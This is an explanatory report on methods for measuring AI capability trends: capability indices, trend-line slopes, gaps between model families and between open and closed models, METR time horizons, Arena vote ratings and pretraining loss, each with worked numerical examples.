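Even a model's score on a single benchmark can hide differences that matter to a buyer. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its analysis was better, but GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation. Somebody who already has the analysis and needs a polished document might do better with the older model.

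### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional IRT extends the formula behind the ECI by giving each model several abilities. With two, it becomes:

score = σ(α(*k*₁*C*₁ + *k*₂*C*₂ − *D*))

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the model's abilities, for example in coding and mathematics, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their weights in the benchmark. Suppose model M has abilities of 2 in coding and 1 in mathematics, and model N has 1 in coding and 2 in mathematics. On a test with a slope of 1, a difficulty of 1.5 and weights of 0.8 for coding and 0.2 for mathematics, M's weighted ability is 1.8 and N's is 1.2, so their predicted scores are 57% and 43%. On a second test that differs only in having the weights swapped, the predicted scores are 43% for M and 57% for N. A one-number scale fitted to these two tests would put M and N at the same level and predict 50% for both models on both tests.

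Estimating more abilities takes far more data. The ECI covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. With one ability, the formula has one capability per model and two values per benchmark, or 382 numbers to estimate. With four abilities, it has four per model and five values per benchmark, or 1,351 numbers. A model can enter the ECI with only four scores in the middle range, which would leave one score for each ability.

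The axes are also harder to define. Replacing the abilities "coding" and "mathematics" with "coding plus mathematics" and "coding minus mathematics" gives the same predictions if the weights are adjusted to match. Fixing two anchor values doesn't determine which pair to use, so an analyst has to add assumptions about what the axes mean.

In summer 2026, researchers ran into both problems when they built a four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI that included people as test-takers. They needed more than one axis because most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both orders. The axes they found were abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and older question-answering tests. Models had surpassed every human group, including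 committees of experts, on the scientific axis, but human experts were still ahead on abstract reasoning.

This version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-dimensional index. But its score matrix was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes, so the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and assumed that each new model in a family was probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis, along with 18 older or small models.

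The assumption about families can create a false trend. A model with few scores on an axis gets a value close to the one the assumption implies, so the family appears to improve whether or not it did. For example, no frontier model had scores on the tests that best define the question-answering axis, so the recent models' positions on it came from the assumption. The researchers sensibly made no forecasts for that axis.

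Complete data make extra abilities much easier to estimate. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on all 109,564 questions in the WILD collection, which covers 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. They used the same software throughout and collected about 7 million answers. Their formula has one general ability that affects every question and several others that affect some questions more than others. They fitted it to 55 models and tested it on the remaining ten, repeating this with 20 random splits.

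For each new model, the program chose questions one at a time, based on the earlier answers. In the one-dimensional case, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. Such a question carries about 2.8 times as much information as one with the same slope and a 90% chance of success. With several abilities, the program chose the questions that would most improve its predictions for other tests. After 16 answers, it predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new models had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. The error fell below 6 points after 128 answers. A one-dimensional version was less accurate.

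Models process text in small units called tokens, and some questions require far more tokens than others. Krumdick and colleagues therefore also divided each question's information by its expected length in tokens. Reaching the 7-point error then took 22,000 tokens, down from 141,000.

These results show that extra abilities can improve predictions, but they are little help with a matrix of developers' reports, which rarely contain answers to individual questions. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, the type that now leads the rankings, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. Much of the predictive power still came from the general ability. Krumdick and colleagues trained the program to predict well from that ability alone, because this kept the estimates stable when few answers were available. BenchPress, which had far sparser data, was most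 accurate with two factors.

### When to use one number and when to use several

One number can account for nearly all the variation in ability among one group of models and much less among another. Suppose a model's ability in a given field typically differs from its general capability by 3 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points among models from several years, it accounts for 10²/(10² + 3²) ≈ 92% of the variation in that field. If the standard deviation among current rivals is 2 points, general capability accounts for 2²/(2² + 3²) ≈ 31% of the variation among them.

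A single scale is the better choice for measuring progress over many years, because differences between generations are much larger than differences in profile, and no set of specialized tests covers the whole period. It is also reasonable for roughly predicting scores on a new test of a familiar kind.

A single overall score is a poor guide for choosing between current models. Astra and Fable 5.1 were 2 points apart overall, but Fable's software score was 3 points above its overall score and Astra's mathematics score was 4 above its own. A company that wants a coding assistant would learn more from the SWE-ECI, and more still from testing both models on its own code. A high rank also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a job. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra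 at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

A general capability score is also an unreliable way to screen for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field. A regulator that examined only models above a certain ECI could miss one built for hacking.

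One number can describe trends within a family if the family's strengths and weaknesses relative to its overall performance stay the same across generations. If every generation of Claude were 3 points better at software than overall, that advantage would cancel out when comparing generations, and the general trend would describe software correctly. The general trend would not describe mathematics correctly. If a Claude model starts 4 points below its general value in mathematics, and its successor gains 10 points overall and closes that gap, Claude has improved by 14 points in mathematics relative to other models.

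## How are a trend line and the gap between two families measured?

An analyst estimates the rate of progress by plotting each model's capability value against its date and fitting a straight line, usually by least squares. The slope of the line is the rate, in points per year. It depends heavily on which models are included, and also on the date and setting chosen for each model.

### Which models belong on the line?

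Suppose a developer has released five models in two years.

| Model | Years since first release | Capability | Named flagship? | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro 1 | 0 | 140 | yes | yes |
| Mini 1 | 0.5 | 129 | no | no |
| Pro 2 | 1 | 152 | yes | yes |
| Pro 3 | 1.5 | 151 | yes | no |
| Max 3 | 2 | 164 | no | yes |

A record here is a higher value than any of the developer's earlier models had, so Pro 1 sets one by default. With *t* for the date and *C* for capability, the least-squares slope is:

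slope = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(*C* − mean *C*) / Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

For all five models, the mean date is 1 and the mean capability is 147.2, which gives 35 / 2.5 = 14 points per year. The same formula gives 8 points per year for the three flagships and 12 for the three record-setters.

The line through every release is so steep because the only small model came early. If the developer had also released a Mini 2 with a capability of 145 at the end of the second year, the slope would have dropped from 14 to about 10, even though its best models would be the same. A line through flagships depends on product names, which companies change. Anthropic's most capable public model was an Opus in May 2026 and a Fable in June. A line through record-setters avoids both problems, so it is the usual choice for studying the frontier.

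The choice matters with real data too. These slopes, in points per year, come from the ECI values of September 1, 2026, that Epoch AI used for its current trend line:

| | Named flagships | Record-setters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 16.0 | 17.3 |

The flagships are the six main GPT models up to GPT-5.6 Sol and the seven Opus models up to Opus 5. Among flagships, Anthropic improved 2.5 points per year faster than OpenAI, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points. Among record-setters, which for OpenAI are mostly the more expensive "Pro" versions, the two companies improved at almost the same pace.

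A single line through record-setting models from across the industry can hide such family trends. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on Epoch AI's line. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that "the frontier trend" and "the OpenAI trend" were almost the same for a while, and that Anthropic's line looked different.

The starting point also needs care, because the first model in any dataset automatically sets a record. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, was the strongest model in Epoch AI's data until GPT-4 came out 18 days later and scored 16 points higher. Epoch AI starts its line for non-reasoning models at GPT-4, which it considers the first genuine frontier model in the data. The resulting slope is 6.4 points per year, and adding LLaMA-65B would raise it to 9.8.

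### Which date and which setting?

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch AI lists both dates and uses the release date for its trend line. If we use o3's announcement date instead and change nothing else, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer sets a record, and the slope since September 2024 falls from 14.2 to 13.1 points per year.

Public release dates are best for measuring what people can use. Internal completion dates would be better for measuring how fast a company's research advances, but outsiders rarely know them. Both give the same slope if the delay between completion and release is always the same. If every model in the invented series had been finished six months before its release, the line would move six months to the left and the record-setters would still gain 12 points per year. But if only Max 3 had waited six months for release, dating the models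 by completion would raise the slope to 15.4.

The effort setting can change a model's score more than a new generation does. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained only 5 points. A trend line should therefore use the same rule to choose every model's setting, such as taking the best-scoring one. If the newest models can use far more computation per task than older ones could, part of the slope will still reflect that extra computation. An analyst who cares about value for money could instead use each model's best score below a fixed cost per task.

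### Why record-setters exaggerate progress

Luck inflates a trend line drawn through record-setting models, just as it inflates the best score among several private variants. Suppose a developer releases ten equally capable models in a year, each with a true value of 150, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The first model's expected estimate is 150, but the highest of the ten has an expected estimate of 150 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 153, so the line rises by about 3 points without any progress. With two releases, the expected rise is 1.1 points, so a developer that releases more models appears to improve faster.

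This bias is smaller when real progress is fast, because new models soon overtake those whose scores were high by luck. It grows if releases become more frequent or the newest estimates are noisier than the old ones. An analyst can estimate its size by simulating models that improve at a known rate, adding realistic errors to their scores, fitting a line to the record-setters and comparing its slope with the known rate.

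Even without noise, a developer that releases more often appears further ahead, because its public models lag less behind its internal work. Suppose two laboratories both improve their internal models by 12 points per year, but one releases its latest model every three months and the other once a year. On average, the first laboratory's best public model is 1.5 months old, and so 1.5 points behind its internal work, while the second's is six months old and 6 points behind. The first therefore appears to be 4.5 points ahead, although the two are equally good. If the second laboratory switches to quarterly releases, its public models will gain those 4.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for faster research.

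The 13 models on Epoch AI's trend line fit it with an R² of about 0.98. This is weak evidence that progress is steady, because each record-setting model scores higher than the last, and any sequence of rising numbers tends to have a high R².

### How uncertain is the slope?

Weighting each ECI score by one over its squared standard error, so that precise estimates count more, goes wrong because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are anchors with no error. They would get infinite weight, and any line fitted to a set of models that includes both would run exactly through them, at 17.7 points per year, whatever the other models scored.

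The errors are also correlated, because the models share benchmarks. If the fit makes a benchmark look harder than it is, every model that did well on it gets too high a value. An error that moves all models up by the same amount has no effect on the slope, while one that stretches the scale makes the whole line steeper. The correlation also affects the gap between two models. For two estimates with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *r*:

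standard error of the gap = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

If both standard errors are 2 points, the gap's standard error is 2.8 points when the errors are independent but only 1.3 points when their correlation is 0.8.

It is therefore better to refit the line many times, each time with a complete set of values from a single fit of the index, so that the errors stay correlated. The draws from the ECI's Bayesian version can serve as these sets. Ideally, the analyst also picks the record-setters again for each refit. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, so it would not be a record-setter in many of the refits.

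For its current line, Epoch AI ran 500 refits, each on a resampled set of benchmark scores. For each refit, it calculated a slope and how widely the models scatter around the line. Combining the 500 results gives a range for the next record-setting model that allows for both errors in the index and the unevenness of releases.

### The frontier slope, then and now

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used models that were the best available at release to estimate that frontier capabilities were rising by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points per year on the ECI (11 to 16).

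Epoch AI currently estimates a rise of 14 points per year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The scatter of the 13 models around the line implies a 95% interval of roughly 12.8 to 15.6, not counting errors in the index. The 2025 estimate also includes earlier years, when progress was slower, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't show that the pace has stayed the same. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated about 15 points per year from April 2024 onward.

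Extended to November 9, 2026, the line reaches 167.9, and the 90% range for a new record-setter is 164.4 to 173.9. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out that day, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe this as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points per year, Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the line. But its score comes from a later fit of the index than the line does, so changes in the index may account for some of the difference. The values can also depend on how perfect scores are clipped (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). Perfect scores are most likely among the strongest models, which matter most for the end of the line.

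### From points to months

The vertical gap between two models or families is the difference in their capability on a given date, in points. The horizontal gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, in months. If the leader's progress follows a straight line, one can be converted into the other:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points / points per year

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units per year, a 0.2-unit gap equals 12 × 0.2 / 0.55 ≈ 4.4 months, or 3.6 to 5.3 months across the interval for the slope. The ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so they concluded that these companies were probably only a few months apart.

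The best available score rises in jumps, so a gap converted to months with the fitted line can differ from the gap between actual release dates. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with an ECI of 139.7, on January 20, 2025. The fitted line had reached that level 2.2 months earlier, but the best public model had passed it only 1.1 months earlier, when OpenAI's o1 raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7.

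Measuring the gap on single benchmarks gives yet another estimate. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so, and finds a gap of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and R1. This method doesn't need a capability scale, but it is also biased towards lucky results, because the first model to pass a threshold often did so partly by chance. This bias favors closed models if evaluators test more of them.

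An analyst also has to decide which date to assign to such a gap. A backward-looking gap is assigned to the date the follower caught up, and a forward-looking gap to the date the leader first reached that level. Forward-looking gaps for recent models are incomplete, because nobody knows yet when an open model will match Fable 5.2. Averaging only the completed gaps would make followers look quicker than they are.

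### How far apart are the leading families?

The lead on the ECI changed twice in the autumn of 2026. This table compares the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at three points in time, using values from Epoch AI, Lee and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart. It converts the gaps into time at a rate of 14 ECI points per year.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
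| End of August | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| After GPT-6 Astra's release | GPT-6 Astra (166) | Claude Fable 5.1 (164) | 2 | 1.7 |
| After Fable 5.2's release | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 8 | 6.9 |

The first two gaps are too small to be sure who was ahead. The third is large, though probably slightly overstated, since Astra's value seems to have risen a little by October. That gap doesn't mean OpenAI needed seven months to respond, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days later, and Hong lists it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI. A gap measured just after one company's release and just before the other's mostly reflects their release schedules, so an average over several months is more informative.

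Google's position in August shows the same problem. Its best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on the ECI, which was 5.4 points behind Fable 5. That gap converts to 4.6 months, although the frontier had actually passed 157.1 almost six months earlier. But Google had released no new model in its larger Pro series since February. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra above Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gaps on the Intelligence Index can't be converted to months with the ECI's slope, because a point means something different on each index.

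### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measured both gaps for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI up to then and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It compared the two models within each refit of the index, so that their shared errors cancelled out. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

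The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points per year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The measured lag is shorter mostly because the 5% rule counts an open model as having caught up while its estimate is still below the closed model's. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. That definition is more natural for most purposes, and the four-month figure is better understood as the lag that the data can clearly establish.

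The gap has been largest in more specialized tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results, which appear here with its general estimates.

| Measure | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ECI, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
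| Cyber ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The table's rows measure different abilities, so they don't show that open models are falling further behind. The rise from three to four months on the general index is also small, and the first figure is an average over almost three years. Epoch AI put the gap for that earlier period at about 7 points, only one point less than in 2026.

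The September 1 data allow a rough update of the general figure if we take Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the best open models of the summer. Kimi K3's release on July 16 cut the gap to Fable 5 from 10.5 points to 5.2. The frontier had passed Kimi K3's level on March 5, so the lag was 4.4 months at release. By the end of August, the lag had grown to 5.9 months because no better open model had appeared, but the gap was still 5.2 points. In the autumn, the closed frontier moved up again, and on the Intelligence Index a change of tests also widened the gap.

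Open models and Chinese models overlap, but they are not the same group. Alibaba, for instance, keeps the weights of some Qwen models private. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Because the gap varies this much, quoting it for a single day can mislead.

### When the two gaps move in opposite directions

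The gap between two families can grow in points while it shrinks in months. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind when the frontier is gaining 8 points per year, which is a lag of 12 months. Later it is 10 points behind, but the frontier is gaining 15 points per year, so the lag is only 8 months. Epoch AI found roughly these rates before and after April 2024. The reverse can happen if the frontier slows down. If its rate drops from 15 points per year to 8 while the gap narrows from 10 points to 7, the lag grows from 8 months to 10.5.

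When the leader launches a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months does not change that day. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower improves, even if the leader releases nothing else.

The gap in points is more useful to a buyer comparing today's models. The lag in months matters more to a government that wants to know how long it has before a capability becomes freely available, and a forward-looking estimate of that lag comes closest to answering its question.

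### What unreleased models hide

All these gaps compare publicly released models. Epoch AI notes that the true gap between open and closed models may be larger, both because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

The public lag is off by the difference between the two sides' release delays. If closed developers typically hold a finished model back for five months and open developers for one, a public lag of four months means the open model was finished eight months after the closed one. If both wait equally long, the public lag is correct, even though neither side's best model is public.

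OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. The first open-weight model with a higher ECI was Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. Using the longer gap assumes that the version announced in December was as capable as the one released in April.

Companies can track their own unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of technical notes, describes a similar scale that Anthropic built from internal and external benchmarks and introduced in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. But such a scale can't show how far Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of OpenAI's, because both companies would have to run the same tests on their models and share the results.

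## Do measures that bypass developers' reports show the same trend?

Developers influence benchmark trends through the scores they publish and the tests they train for. Three other measures don't depend on the benchmarks in a company's announcement: the length of the tasks a model can complete, ratings based on users' votes, and how well a model predicts text. Each has its own selection problem.

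### Difficulty in human hours

The nonprofit METR times people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured in human time, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

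METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's length is ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as:

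chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from models' scores. A model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which tests other models took.

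Donahue lists METR's horizons for GPT-5.2 as 352 minutes at 50% success and 66 minutes at 80%. The logit of success is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, and the two lengths are log₂(352/66) ≈ 2.42 doublings apart, so the slope β is 1.39/2.42 ≈ 0.57 logits per doubling. Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, with horizons of 719 and 70 minutes, so it is far ahead of GPT-5.2 at 50% success but almost level with it at 80%.

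METR's choice of models also leaves gaps. As of May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says that it has limited capacity, and that it publishes every estimate for a public model that it is confident in. Under that policy, it would not withhold an estimate because a model did poorly. But it is hardest to be confident in estimates for models that solve nearly all the tasks, so the strongest models may be missing from the end of the trend.

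### What a new set of tasks changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
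| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means the growth rate is about 26% higher (165/131 ≈ 1.26). METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is roughly the reduction in doubling time. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models.

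METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. Any index has this problem when its tests change. Changing the harness had a smaller effect overall, although it reduced GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

The revision also raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the other lengths are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

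The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to its fastest people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

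A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

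### The 16-hour ceiling

In February 2026, METR (2026) said that even the revised suite was nearly saturated. The best models now fail few of its tasks, so small choices in the analysis affect the results more. When METR corrected a modelling mistake that March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in Donahue's table runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

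The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

METR broadened the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, and found none of the designs useful.

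### Ratings from votes

Arena, the voting site formerly known as Chatbot Arena, turns its users' votes into ratings with a formula like the one in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A wins 64% of its votes against B, its rating is 100 points higher. A 76% share means a 200-point lead, and 91% means a 400-point lead. The 17-point gap between two copies of the same Cohere model, mentioned earlier, corresponds to winning only 52.4% of the votes. With many models, a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

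As on the ECI, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Comparing distant generations requires a chain of opponents between them, because a model 800 points ahead wins 99% of the time, and a few stray votes can greatly change a gap estimated from direct matches.

A model's rating depends on which opponents it faces. Suppose other votes have given models C and D the same rating, and model A beats C 76% of the time but D only 64%, perhaps because D writes in a style that voters like. If A faces them equally often, it wins 70% of its votes and is rated 147 points above them. If nine tenths of its votes are against C, it wins 74.8% and is rated 189 points above them, a gain of 42 points only because it faces C more often.

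A model's rating also depends on what voters ask about. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes against model B on coding questions, but only 40% on writing questions. If the questions are split evenly, A wins 55% of all votes and leads by 35 rating points. If only a fifth are about coding, A wins 46% and trails by 28 rating points, although neither model has changed.

Voters may also be unable to tell which of two answers to a difficult question is better. If A's answer is better 90% of the time, but voters recognize the better answer in only half the cases and guess in the rest, A wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the votes. Its rating lead is then 147 points instead of 382. As models' answers become harder for voters to check, progress may appear to slow in the ratings even when it hasn't.

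The site avoids selective reporting of benchmarks by relying on self-selected voters and the questions they ask. Developers can still influence the result by testing private variants and releasing the one voters prefer.

### Predicting the next token

Before a developer teaches a model to answer questions, it trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the base model does this on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, then

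loss = −(ln 0.50 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.80) / 3 ≈ 0.77

This average is also called log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The measure has no questions for a developer to select, and effort settings don't affect it.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its internal code. The accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposes using loss to compare developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

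METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. With an earlier slope of 0.04, the same recent progress would be only 3.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

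The change may also be specific to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. This explanation fits the long flat stretch and, if correct, would make the 2026 slope a poor guide to the industry's long-run pace.

### Why one company's loss can't rank its rivals

Models divide text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token aren't comparable. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of code.

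| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 200 | 0.95 | 190 | 0.19 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the text better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters solves this problem if both developers report the necessary figures. The problem can also arise within one family. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

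The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI's models have probably seen more code in OpenAI's style than Claude or Gemini has, which would give them an advantage on this test. The code is private, so other companies can't run their models on it.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the two series can't be compared directly because they use different data (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). Each company still chooses which text and models to use and when to publish.

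Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the ECI, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

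### From capability to task length

In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested whether their benchmark-based capability values could predict METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability, *C*, and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the formula, in minutes, was:

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This table compares the formula with the version 1.1 horizons that Donahue lists.

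| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 203 minutes |

Some of these models may have helped to determine the formula, so the match is partly built in. The formula also converts a rate of progress into a doubling time. At 0.55 capability units per year, horizons grow by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 per year, so:

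doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months

The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about 5 months, but the calculation in its footnote gives about 4. A doubling time of 5 months would require progress of 0.45 units per year, which is the bottom of the paper's 95% interval. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 5.4 months with version 1 of its tasks and is 4.3 months with version 1.1, so the corrected figure of about 4 months is closer to the estimate from the newer tasks.

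### How much does the agreement prove?

Two measures could have an R² of 0.85 without agreeing at all on which models are unusually good for their time, because almost any two measures that rise over time will be highly correlated. Suppose general progress accounts for 92% of the variation in each measure, as in the earlier example of models from several years, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The correlation is then 0.92, and the R² is 0.85.

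Models released close together provide a better test. Donahue's data have six from November 2025 to February 2026.

| Model | Capability (Donahue's scale) | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 177.0 | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 173.8 | 5.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 169.7 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 167.6 | 4.9 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 166.8 | 3.7 hours |
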